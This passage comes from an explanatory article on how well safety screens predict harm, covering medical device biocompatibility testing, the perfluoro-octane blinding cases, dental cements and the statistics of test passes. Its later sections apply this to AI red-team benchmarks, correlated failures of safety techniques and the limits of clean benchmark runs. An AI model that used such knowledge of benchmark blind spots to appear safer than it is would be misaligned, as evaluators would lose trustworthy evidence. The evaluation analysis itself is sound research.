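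Many devices never go through a clinical trial. In the United States, many low-risk devices need no premarket submission, and most devices that FDA reviews follow the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, and most 510(k) submissions contain no clinical data.

The European Union's medical device regulation requires a clinical evaluation, but the manufacturer can often base it on published studies or on data from an equivalent device. Article 61 generally requires a new clinical investigation for implants and the highest-risk devices. Exceptions include some modifications of a manufacturer's own products and familiar items such as sutures, screws and plates, if enough clinical data already exist. The coated plate might therefore reach patients without a trial in either market, although a regulator could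 well ask for one because the coating is new.

Biological evaluation has a firmer place in European law. According to *Revision of ISO 10993-1* (2025), an article from the German certification company TÜV NORD, Annex I of the EU's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to show that they have identified, assessed and controlled biological risks. The regulation does not prescribe a format for the evaluation plan, so companies use ISO 10993-1 as the accepted state of the art.

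Completing the ISO process does not amount to market approval, because FDA decides on the whole device after considering the biological evaluation together with other laboratory tests, any clinical studies and experience after sale.

### Changes and experience after sale

The evaluation continues after the company starts selling the plate. Any change to its composition, manufacturing, shape or intended use could mean that the old evidence no longer applies.

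Changes that seem minor can affect a device's safety. FDA describes a manufacturer that stops dipping an implant in acid and treats the surface differently. The acid may also have been removing substances that cause fever, although nobody used it for that purpose. Without it, patients could develop a fever from an implant that has the same material and shape as before. Even changing a part that never touches the patient can have an effect, because heat used to attach the new part may alter a neighbouring part that does touch the patient.

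Reopening the evaluation does not always require repeating the tests. A chemical comparison may show that the altered plate releases the same substances as before, and a written explanation may be enough to answer the remaining questions. ISO also does not require manufacturers to retest devices already on the market that have established and acceptable safety records.

Experience after sale can reveal problems that are too rare to appear in a trial or that take years to develop. But as in clinical studies, doctors often cannot tell whether the material caused a problem, and the company learns only about reactions that someone reports.

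Patient data can also improve the earlier tests. FDA reports that clinical studies of some absorbable devices, which the body gradually breaks down, showed that laboratory and animal studies had not accurately predicted how the devices would be absorbed. Developers could then use a better laboratory model for the next generation of devices.

### What the 2025 edition changed

According to NAMSA, risk management first appeared in Part 1 of the standard in 2009, and the 2018 edition gave it more emphasis. The 2025 edition reorganises the whole document around ISO 14971, the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It also adds foreseeable misuse to an evaluation that had focused on intended use. Previously, some manufacturers had limited the evaluation by specifying a short duration of use in their instructions, even when longer use was feasible.

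The 2018 edition had one table of devices and biological effects, with separate categories for implants and for devices that connect the inside of the body to the outside. The 2025 edition has four tables, one for each kind of contact. It also removes the column for physical and chemical information, which some readers had mistaken for a requirement to do laboratory analysis in every case. Manufacturers still need that information to identify hazards.

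Some requirements became broader. NSAI reports that manufacturers must now consider the risk of genetic damage for all devices with prolonged contact, except those that touch only skin. They must also consider the risk of cancer for every long-term device whose chronic toxicity they evaluate. ISO's committee is preparing six guidance documents to help manufacturers apply the new edition, including one on foreseeable misuse and one on estimating risk.

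FDA has accepted most of the new edition for use in submissions. NAMSA's *The FDA's Recognition of ISO 10993-1:2025* dates the recognition to 25 May 2026. FDA's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), a notice scheduled for publication in August, lists the new edition as the replacement for the earlier entry. A transition period applies, and FDA's guidance still follows the 2018 edition. The guidance differs from the new edition on some points, such as which devices with prolonged contact need an evaluation for genetic damage.

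The most important exception is the clause on estimating biological risk, which FDA does not recognise. Exponent's *How does agency recognition of ISO 10993-1:2025 signals a shift toward risk-based* (2026) explains that FDA considers the clause to conflict with ISO 14971. NAMSA notes that the agency has given no further detail. A manufacturer in the United States can therefore follow the new edition for most of the process, but has to use ISO 14971 to justify concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable.

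## How well cell tests predict harm in patients

Cell tests produce both false passes and false alarms. The clearest false pass comes from eye surgery, and dental researchers have known about false alarms since the 1970s. These cases don't show how often cell tests are wrong, because researchers studied the products after noticing a problem.

### The retinal surgery cases

Perfluoro-octane is a clear liquid made of carbon and fluorine, 1.77 times as dense as water. Surgeons use it to repair detachments of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They inject it into the eye, where its weight presses the retina back into place, and normally remove it before the operation ends.

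Between 2013 and 2016, three brands of perfluoro-octane blinded patients. Coco-Martin, Andrés-Iglesias and colleagues (2021), in *Intraocular toxicity caused by MEROCTANE perfluorocarbon liquid*, write of hundreds of blind eyes worldwide and give these figures:

| Product and country of manufacture | Years | Patients in Spain | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meroctane (Turkey) | 2013 | 4 | Chile (at least 24) |
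| Ala Octa (Germany) | 2014–2015 | 117 | Switzerland (at least 48), France, Italy, Sweden, Saudi Arabia |
| Bio Octane Plus (India) | 2016 | 4 | none listed |

The list of other countries comes largely from doctors' publications and conference talks, so the true numbers may be higher. When the Spanish doctors first presented their cases in 2016, some companies said at conferences that the problem was limited to Spain.

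Coco-Martin and colleagues describe 18 of the Meroctane patients in detail, four from Spain and 14 from Chile. Experienced surgeons had operated on all of them without complications. Twelve of the Chilean patients ended up unable to perceive any light with the treated eye, and the other two could perceive only light. Some had seen very little before the operation, but three had started with vision of 20/80 or better.

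The damage itself pointed to the liquid, because in several patients it had a visible edge where the bubble had touched the retina.

All three products had the CE mark, which medical devices need to be sold in the European Union. A Czech testing institute had certified Meroctane. Ala Octa had passed an ISO 10993-5 test using the extract method at Eurofins, a commercial laboratory.

### Why the extract test missed the poison

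The extract test relies on anything toxic in the product moving into the watery medium that the laboratory later puts on the cells. That is often a reasonable assumption for plastic tubing, but perfluoro-octane does not mix with water, and it evaporates quickly. The laboratory stirs it with the medium for a day and then transfers only the medium to the cells, so any contaminant that stays in the perfluoro-octane never reaches them.

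The ISO procedure also calls for only 0.2 grams of product per millilitre of medium, which is about a ninth of a millilitre for such a dense liquid. During surgery, the undiluted liquid lies directly on the retina.

Srivastava, Alonso-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison between direct contact and extract exposure methods for PFO cytotoxicity evaluation*, tested suspect lots of Ala Octa by both methods. For the direct contact test, they put 80 microlitres on the cells and covered it with 120 microlitres of culture medium, which floated on top and stopped it evaporating. After 30 or 60 minutes they washed both liquids off, let the cells grow for one or three days, and measured viability with the MTT dye. Cells under clean perfluoro-octane from other manufacturers stayed healthy, so the weight of the liquid did not harm them.

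Viability below 70% counts as a fail. The direct contact figures here are for human retinal cells, a day after 30 minutes of contact:

| Ala Octa lot | Viability in the extract test | Viability in the direct contact test |
|---|---|---|
| 080714 | 104% | 53% |
| 061014 | 106% | about 1% |
| 171214 | 93% | 1% |

At least 95% of cells remained viable in direct contact with an Ala Octa lot that nobody suspected, so the new test did not fail everything from that manufacturer.

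Direct contact seems to have mattered more than the type of cell. The extract test used mouse cells, and Srivastava and colleagues argue that retinal cells are more realistic. But their mouse cells also died in direct contact, with only 0.3% surviving lot 061014. They also cite a study of another manufacturer's toxic perfluoro-octane in which retinal cells exposed to an extract showed no damage. The extract and direct-contact tests used different dyes and reading times, but those differences are unlikely to account for a drop from 106% to 1%.

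A direct contact test can also give a false pass. One day after 30 minutes of contact with lots 180214 and 080714, 59% and 53% of the retinal cells were viable. By the third day the surviving cells had multiplied, and the readings had risen to 89% and 90%. A laboratory that measured only on the third day would have passed both lots. When the contact lasted 60 minutes, both lots failed on both days. Srivastava and colleagues recommend measuring at more than one time.

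ISO 10993-5 had allowed direct contact testing all along, and testing an extract of this liquid is hard to reconcile with the standard's aim of imitating clinical use.

### One batch passes and another blinds

Even a well-chosen test applies only to the batch tested. When Coco-Martin and colleagues put two batches of Meroctane through a direct contact test, one left 9% of cells viable and the other 100%. The first had gone to Chile, where it injured all 14 patients in their study. The second had gone to Spain, and nobody had reported acute injuries from it. The toxic sample was past its expiry date when they analysed it, so it may have changed since the operations.

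The toxicity of Ala Octa also varied between lots. Its manufacturer bought raw perfluoro-octane in 20-litre tanks, drew off two litres at a time and packed it into vials. The lot packed in February 2014 left 59% of retinal cells viable, and the one packed in December left 1%. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the liquid became more toxic over time. These two lots came from different tanks, which could explain some of the difference, but viability also fell to 34% in an April lot from the same tank as the February one.

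Coco-Martin and colleagues say that many companies resist testing every batch, arguing that one batch's result holds for the rest. With perfluoro-octane, that means using the result from a clean test article to judge a toxic product.

The amount of cell damage also predicted harm in patients poorly. Menz, Feltgen and colleagues (2019), in *Hydrofluoric Acid and Other Impurities in Toxic Perfluorooctane Batches*, list 49 Spanish cases for an Ala Octa batch that inhibited cell growth by 40%, and eight for a batch that inhibited it by 94%. Hospitals may have used more of the first batch, so the counts do not show which was more dangerous. But doctors had reported no significant difference in the severity of injuries from different batches.

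### Chemical purity or cell tests

The two research groups emphasise different remedies. Menz works for Pharmpur, a German company that makes highly purified perfluoro-octane, and his team approached the problem through chemistry.

Perfluoro-octane is octane with fluorine in place of every hydrogen atom. If the replacement is incomplete, some molecules keep a few hydrogen atoms, and some of those molecules are unstable. They can break down and release hydrofluoric acid, which penetrates deep into tissue. The H-value measures this contamination. A chemist treats the liquid with a strong base, which splits hydrogen fluoride off the unstable molecules, and then measures the fluoride. The result should be no more than 10 parts per million, the lowest level the method can detect. The eight Ala Octa batches had values from 1,400 to 4,500.

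Menz and colleagues also shook the contaminated liquid with olive oil, a stand-in for the fatty membranes of cells. One round removed nearly all the fluoride from a sample of raw material and about two-thirds from a finished batch, while water needed several rounds. This suggests how a contaminant could pass quickly into the retina but only slowly into a watery extract. The experiment did not involve eyes, so the conclusion that hydrofluoric acid was the main cause is still partly inferred from chemistry and from the resemblance to acid burns.

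Purifying one of the most toxic batches gave a stronger result. Without the impurities, the liquid no longer inhibited cell growth, so the perfluoro-octane itself was not toxic to the cells. Purification removed many substances together, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of them did the most damage.

The case for chemical testing is especially clear in one batch, which inhibited cell growth by only 23%, within ISO's 30% allowance, but had an H-value of 3,200. A manufacturer relying on the cell result would have released it. Menz and colleagues list no Spanish cases for that batch, so we don't know whether it would have been a false pass.

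But a chemist can miss a contaminant that nobody thought to look for. All three manufacturers had said their product was more than 99% pure, but some contaminants are dangerous in tiny amounts. The contaminant in Bio Octane Plus was tributyltin bromide. It contains no fluorine, so the H-value would presumably not have reflected it, but the contaminated liquid killed 99% of cells in a direct contact test.

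Coco-Martin and colleagues therefore want both chemical analysis and a cell test on every batch. Menz and colleagues want manufacturers to check every batch against a chemical specification, but regard multi-stage purification as the real solution. Each group has an interest in its own proposal, since Pharmpur sells the purified liquid and the Spanish researchers developed the direct contact method. Their evidence is still compatible, because purification prevents the contamination and a cell test can catch some problems the chemists did not expect.

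A European expert panel combines the two approaches in *A minimum specification dataset for liquid ocular endotamponades*, its recommendations for liquids that surgeons put inside the eye to hold the retina in place. For perfluoro-octane, the panel recommends an H-value below 10 parts per million together with direct contact testing. It also asks manufacturers to state the cell lines, contact time and other test conditions.

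In 2020, ISO revised ISO 16672 (*Ophthalmic implants*), its standard for these products. The new edition adds a clause on testing perfluorocarbon liquids for cytotoxicity and substantially revises the one on contaminants. According to Coco-Martin and colleagues, the new edition accounts for the liquids' volatility and tendency to repel water. European standards bodies adopted the ISO text unchanged in 2021, and ISO marked the standard for revision in July 2026.

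### Toxic in the dish, mild in the tooth

Tests of dental fillings show the opposite error. A tooth's enamel covers a hard layer called dentin, which surrounds the pulp, the soft living tissue that contains the nerve. To check whether a filling material harms the pulp, researchers can expose cells to it in a dish, implant it in an animal's tissue, or place it in a prepared cavity in a tooth and later examine the pulp under a microscope. Dental researchers call the last method a usage test.

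Mjör, Hensten-Pettersen and Skogedal compared cell culture, implantation and usage tests in 1977, using silicate cement, zinc oxide-eugenol cement and a composite resin. The cell culture results did not agree with those of the implantation or usage tests. Wataha, Hanks and colleagues (1994) report this finding in *Cytotoxicity of components of resins and other dental restorative materials*, along with a similar one by Spångberg from 1978. They add that cell tests also disagreed with one another when Hensten-Pettersen and Helgeland put the same kinds of material through four direct contact tests.

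Zinc oxide-eugenol is the most striking of these materials because dentists have used it since the 1890s, often for temporary fillings, yet it fails a standard cell test badly. Kwon, Illeperuma and colleagues (2014), in *Cytotoxicity evaluation of zinc oxide-eugenol and non-eugenol cements*, prepared extracts of four temporary cements, two with eugenol and two without, under ISO conditions and tested them on three kinds of cell. At full strength, viability was below 40% in 11 of the 12 combinations of cement and cell and 66% in the other, so all 12 would fail the 70% threshold.

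The same type of cement has a very good record in teeth. A report from the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) describes zinc oxide-eugenol as causing little or no irritation of the pulp and as having become almost a standard for judging other cements. A manufacturer that treated the cell test as decisive would have rejected one of the mildest materials dentists had.

Wataha and colleagues explain the discrepancy by noting that a cell test mostly measures hazard, while risk depends on how much of the toxic substance reaches living tissue and for how long.

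### Barriers, dose and time

In a filled tooth, dentin usually separates the cement from the pulp. According to the review *Biologic properties of eugenol and zinc oxide-eugenol* (1992), only small quantities of eugenol diffuse through the dentin. At low concentrations, eugenol reduces inflammation and numbs the pulp, which may help the pulp heal. At high concentrations it kills cells, and putting it directly on the pulp can cause extensive damage. The cell test therefore correctly shows that eugenol can kill cells, and its result counts as a false alarm only because dentists normally keep the cement away from the pulp.

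Researchers can add the missing barrier to the laboratory test. In *Cytotoxicity Testing of Temporary Luting Cements with Two- and Three-Dimensional Cultures*, two cements were toxic to a single layer of pulp cells from cattle teeth, but none of the cements was toxic in a test with a dentin barrier. Kwon and colleagues also found one of the two, RelyX Temp NE, toxic. The cells in the barrier test were also grown in a three-dimensional culture, which may have made them hardier, so the dentin may not explain the whole difference.

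Dentin does not block every harmful substance. Wataha and colleagues describe an experiment with tooth-bleaching agents on one side of a dentin disc and culture medium on the other. After an hour, enough hydrogen peroxide had passed through the disc to make the medium about as harmful to cells as an equivalent dose of pure peroxide. A manufacturer therefore cannot use a barrier to excuse a bad cell result unless it has checked that the barrier blocks the substance in question.

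With perfluoro-octane, the mismatch was reversed. The liquid touched the patient's retina directly, but the laboratory exposed cells only to a watery extract of it.

Dose can change a result just as much. When Kwon and colleagues diluted the extract of one cement by half, viability was 11% for the mouse cells but 101% for ordinary human gum cells. That result alone does not justify discounting failures in mouse cells. Moharamzadeh, Brook and Van Noort (2009), in *Biocompatibility of Resin-based Dental Materials*, cite studies in which human cells were more sensitive and note that the ranking changes with the method of measurement.

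Wataha and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, comparing the concentration of each ingredient that harms cells with the concentration that occurs in the tooth. Mixtures complicate the comparison. Silver and copper together did less damage to cells than the sum of their separate effects, and other combinations could do more damage than the sum.

Cells may survive a short exposure to a dose that would kill them over several days. In work that Wataha and colleagues describe, the concentration of copper needed to halve cell activity fell about 15-fold as the exposure lengthened to 72 hours. A 24-hour test may therefore overstate the danger of a product that touches tissue for a few minutes and understate that of one that stays there for months. Cells can also recover from some damage. Those exposed to Bis-GMA, a common resin ingredient, could recover after researchers removed it, but only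 if the concentration had been low enough.

The extraction liquid also affects the dose, as the serum seems to have done with the PVC tubing. Moharamzadeh and colleagues describe a comparison in which a salt-water extract was toxic to cells but a culture-medium extract was not, so the choice of liquid alone could produce a false pass.

### Harm that a dish of cells cannot show

Even with better extraction and more realistic doses, cell tests would still miss some harms. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Smart biomaterials in restorative dentistry* that these tests cannot reproduce the mouth's saliva, chewing forces, mixed bacteria and immune defences. They consider such tests insufficient for predicting what will happen in patients.

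Cell tests can't detect allergic reactions, for example. Some orthodontic alloys are more than half nickel and can release enough of it to cause an allergic reaction, but cells in a dish can react to nickel only as a poison.

A standard cell test does not reproduce wear either. The extract does not contain the particles that tendons might rub off a coated bone plate in its fifth year, and the cells cannot show how the body would respond to them.

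Perfluorocarbon liquids can slowly damage the eye even without the contaminants that blinded the surgical patients. ISO classes them as ophthalmic implants, and they sometimes stay in the eye after surgery. The review *Perfluorocarbon Liquid* describes animal studies of this exposure. Pig eyes showed no changes in the retina after up to three hours. When the liquid stayed in an eye for one to two weeks, macrophages (immune cells that engulf foreign material) appeared in the retina. With longer exposure, layers of the retina gradually thinned.

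The thinning occurred only in the lower part of the retina, and researchers attribute it to prolonged pressure from the heavy liquid. An extract test cannot detect pressure damage because the liquid's weight never rests on the cells. A longer test with the liquid itself might reveal some of the damage. The review mentions laboratory studies in which perfluoro-octane was toxic to retinal cells after seven days and its weight injured the retina's nerve cells. But a dish of retinal cells alone would not show macrophages moving in from elsewhere in the body.

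## What a passed test proves: the arithmetic of screening

Nobody knows how often cell tests pass harmful devices, but for any assumed error rate we can calculate how likely it is that a device that passes is harmful. The calculation requires the test's sensitivity, its specificity, and the base rate, which is the share of devices entering the test that are harmful.

### The chance of harm after a pass or a fail

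In the 52-laboratory comparison of plastic tubing, 32 laboratories flagged the PVC and 48 passed the polyethylene, which would give a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 92%. As an illustration, suppose a laboratory with those error rates screens 1,000 products, 10% of which are harmful (an invented base rate).

| Result | Harmful products | Harmless products | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
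| Pass | 38 | 831 | 4.4% |
| Fail | 62 | 69 | 47% |

Before the test, each device had a 10% chance of being harmful. A pass lowers that to about 4.4%, and a fail raises it to about 47%. More than half of the devices that fail are harmless, which is a good reason to investigate a failure before rejecting the device.

For other error rates, let b be the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity:

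Chance of harm after a pass = b(1 − Se) ÷ [b(1 − Se) + (1 − b)Sp]

Chance of harm after a fail = b × Se ÷ [b × Se + (1 − b)(1 − Sp)]

In both formulas, the part before the division sign is the share of all products that are harmful and get that result. The part in square brackets is the share of all products that get that result.

The calculation is shorter using odds. A 10% chance of harm is odds of 1 to 9. A pass multiplies those odds by (1 − Se) ÷ Sp, which is about 0.42 here, and a fail multiplies them by Se ÷ (1 − Sp), which is 8. Statisticians call these multipliers likelihood ratios. A multiplier of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, so in this example a fail is much stronger evidence than a pass.

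The multipliers stay the same if the base rate changes, but the final chance of harm does not:

| Base rate | Chance of harm after a pass | Chance of harm after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 47% |
| 50% | 29% | 89% |

A weak test can look impressive when harm is rare. If 1% of products are harmful, a company could truthfully say that 99.6% of the products that passed its test were harmless, but 99% of all the products it tested were harmless anyway.

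### Why 62% is not the test's true sensitivity

Gruber and Nickel sent every laboratory the same PVC, so their 62% is the share of laboratories that flagged that one material. It doesn't measure the test's sensitivity, which would require testing many harmful materials.

Other data on the same test would give very different figures: 100% for the toxic films in ISO's 2006 study, and 84% for the PVC among laboratories that used 10% serum. It is also debatable whether the PVC belongs among the harmful items.

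To measure sensitivity properly, researchers compare the test's results with a reference standard, an independent and more authoritative way to establish which items are harmful. In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) evaluated a small device this way, in which human liver cells grow beside channels of flowing liquid. They used 27 drugs whose effects on patients' livers were already known, and the staff who gave the doses and analysed the results did not know which drug was which. The sensitivity was 87% and the specificity 100%. Many members of the team worked for the company that sells the chip, and 27 drugs is a small sample, but the design is sound. A similar study of ISO 10993-5 would need dozens of devices with well-understood records in patients.

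A carefully measured sensitivity may not hold for a different group. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares patients with a known infection from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. A second study uses the general population, where more people are near the borderline, and reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%.

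If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected on the first study's figures and a 50% chance on the second's. For a patient who tests negative, the formula above gives a 0.3% chance of infection on the first study's figures and 3.3% on the second's, so a doctor who relied on the first study could underestimate the remaining risk nearly tenfold.

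Very toxic films are easy to tell apart from clean polyethylene, so a laboratory that validates its cell test on these materials will probably overestimate its ability to catch an ordinary product with a moderate amount of residue.

### Adding a second test

Suppose we run a second test with the same error rates on the 869 products that passed. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it catches 62% of the 38 harmful products that remain. About 15 harmful products and 767 harmless ones pass both tests, so a product that passes both has about a 1.9% chance of being harmful.

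If the second test gives every product the same result as the first, all 869 pass again and the chance that a passing product is harmful stays at 4.4%. If it misses the same 38 harmful products but fails some of the harmless ones that passed the first test, that chance would rise slightly, to 4.7%.

Something close to this happened with a repeated test for bowel cancer. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, examined 1,309 patients who had each taken two tests for traces of blood in their stool. Ten of the patients had cancer, and the first test caught nine of them. If the two tests had been independent, using both should have raised the sensitivity from 90% to 99%. But the second test also missed the tenth patient, so the sensitivity stayed at 90%, while 48 more patients without cancer received a positive result. Ten cancers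 are too few to settle how strongly the two tests depend on each other, but both may have missed the tenth cancer simply because the tumour was not bleeding, and repeating the test does not help to detect a tumour that does not bleed.

Two tests that work in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes, as *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* notes. Buyers often cannot check for this because manufacturers typically do not report how their test's errors relate to those of other tests, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*.

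The stages of a screening process should therefore fail in different ways. The toxic perfluoro-octane would probably have passed a second extract test too, but the direct contact test detected its toxicity.

A second test with different weaknesses can be worth having even if it is less sensitive overall. Suppose it catches only 40% of harmful products but is independent of the first test and has the same specificity. A product that passes both tests then has a 2.9% chance of being harmful, compared with 4.4% if the second test is more sensitive but repeats the first one's errors. Adding a test also produces more false alarms. With two independent tests of 92% specificity, about 133 of the 900 harmless products fail at least one test, compared with 69 for one test alone.

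*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI safety techniques. If a developer uses ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is still 10%. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses. Their comparison of seven techniques is theoretical, and they conclude only tentatively that many of the weaknesses are shared.

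Shared errors are also likely when developers use several AI models to check the same output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. The overlap is greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a benchmark test in which 15 models voted on each answer. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly. Legal questions are not safety tests, but a developer should not assume that 15 models provide 15 independent checks.

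### Rare harms and the rule of three

Many clinical studies and AI benchmarks run repeated trials and count the failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, after 300 trials with no failures, the limit is about 1%.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, find the upper limit by setting this chance equal to 5%:

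(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. The shortcut is less accurate for small samples. For ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

Carter and Woolson's example shows how little a small study with no adverse events can establish. Up to 31% of patients who receive initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin are expected to lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. That may justify a larger study, but the treatment could still leave many patients with hearing loss.

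The 95% limit means that if the true rate were above it, fewer than 5% of such studies would be clean. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit. The limit is also not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower or even zero.

Reviewers of medical studies also need to know how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises. If nobody in a trial checks the patients' hearing, the trial will record no hearing loss, and the rule of three will then give a reassuring but meaningless limit on the risk.

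A product that rarely fails can still do a lot of harm if it is widely used. A chatbot that gives one harmful answer in every 1,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 300 prompts without a failure. In a million conversations with one answer each, it would give about 1,000 harmful answers. This is a reason to limit exposure at first.

### How far a clean benchmark shifts belief

The rule of three gives a limit on the harm rate but does not show how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two possibilities. Either the model gives harmful answers at some worrying rate p, or it does so at an acceptable rate, which in most of Kaur's examples is half of p. After n prompts with no harmful answer, the odds in favour of the worrying rate change by this factor:

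[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]^n

This is the same kind of multiplier as (1 − Se) ÷ Sp. It is the chance that the worse model produces a clean run divided by the chance that the better model does.

When the worrying failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean run on 138 prompts halves the odds that the model has the worrying rate. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the worrying rate at a third. A clean run on all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, would divide the original odds by about 14.

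At a tenth of those rates, 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 clean prompts multiply the odds that the model is the worse one by 0.77. A person who began at 50% would move only to about 44%. A clean run is weak evidence here because the worse model would produce one 59% of the time and the better model 77% of the time.

Kaur gives the number of clean prompts needed for larger shifts, again comparing each rate with one half as high:

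| Worrying harm rate | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Halving the odds takes about 1.4 ÷ p prompts. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run cannot halve the odds for any harm rarer than about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The paper does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, because those rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

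How much a clean result must shift the odds depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. It should then require a clean result to divide those odds by 100. In the table, this takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, which is practical, and more than 92,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

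Kaur is partly defending benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. A modest benchmark can provide substantial evidence about frequent harms. But a clean run is hard to achieve, because even a model with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% would get through 520 prompts without a failure only about 7% of the time. A developer with a satisfactory model should therefore usually expect a few failures.

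The significance of one harmful answer depends on the failure rates being compared. At the 0.1% level, a single failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the worse rate by 1.54, which is stronger evidence than a clean run. At the 1% level, a single failure favours the better rate, because the worse model would fail about five times on average. If the question is whether the model can produce a dangerous answer at all, one reproducible example is nearly conclusive, and a clean run is almost no evidence either way.

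### What Kaur's calculation assumes

The bound treats prompts as approximately independent, but benchmark writers often produce many versions of one request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics to calculate that 520 prompts would be equivalent to only about 274 independent ones if they came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 between results within each group.

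Published results do not always allow this correction. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 test prompts. But the company sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. A reader can estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful answer, but not how often a user would receive one.

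Another assumption is that the scoring rule stays fixed, because it determines what counts as a harmful answer. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers will usually produce a higher harm rate, so a clean run is harder to achieve but better evidence.

The hardest part is connecting the benchmark to deployment. Even a million prompts without a harmful response put no limit on the harm rate for a kind of request the benchmark omits. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

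Kaur also had to assume the harm rates, because developers have published few reliable estimates. The formula also applies to red-team trials, where the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often an attack succeeds against an unsafe model than against a safe one.

### Better tests or more tests

Adding prompts to a benchmark makes its result more precise, but it does not make the benchmark better at predicting harm in use. Drug companies face a similar choice between running more tests and finding better ones. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) start from the puzzle that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though screening became much faster and cheaper.

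Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model in which every candidate drug has a score on a laboratory screen and a true value in patients. They define a screen's predictive validity as how well its ranking of candidates matches their ranking by true value, and they measure it by the correlation between scores and true values. A correlation of 1 means the screen ranks the drugs perfectly, and 0 means its scores are useless. In the model, a company keeps only the highest-scoring candidates, so screening more of them lets it be more selective.

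For much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 (from 0.4 to 0.5, for example) increased the share of good drugs among those selected by more than screening ten times as many candidates did. In some cases, a 0.1 increase could offset a 100-fold difference in the number of candidates screened. When the correlation was very low, even several orders of magnitude more screening hardly helped, because the company was selecting more strictly on a score that had little to do with how well the drugs worked in patients.

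They found the same pattern with several tests in a row. In one set of simulations, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests with correlations of 0.6 found one for every 70, and a smaller share of the drugs they selected were good. Adding a second test could even make the selection worse if its results correlated strongly with the first test's but only weakly with results in patients.

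These figures come from simulations that assume bell-shaped distributions and a search for rare successes. Scannell and Bosley often got similar results with other distributions, but they expect different numbers where most candidates are good, as may be true of medical devices made from familiar materials. They hypothesize that the cost of drugs has risen because researchers stop using the most predictive disease models once those models have led to good treatments, and are left with worse models for the remaining diseases.

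The general argument still applies to safety screening. A developer who adds thousands of variations on the same benchmark prompts might learn more from a smaller set that better represents how people will use or attack the system.

Predictive validity is hard to manage because it is hard to measure. A company can easily count the candidates it screens, but it cannot give thousands of drugs to patients to check its screen's rankings. It usually learns only what happens to the candidates that passed. Even for those, the first check is normally the next laboratory or animal test, which may share the screen's faults. The two can therefore give consistent results for years while both predict results in patients badly. Scannell and Bosley recommend testing screens on standard collections of drugs whose effects in people are already known, which is essentially what Ewart's team did with the liver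 chip.

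## Benchmarks as the first stage for AI systems

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, shows how many choices go into a single AI benchmark score. It measures how well models repair software rather than how safe they are, but developers build performance and safety benchmarks in much the same way. Researchers have also documented the faults of SWE-bench Verified in unusual detail.

### How a model's answer becomes a score

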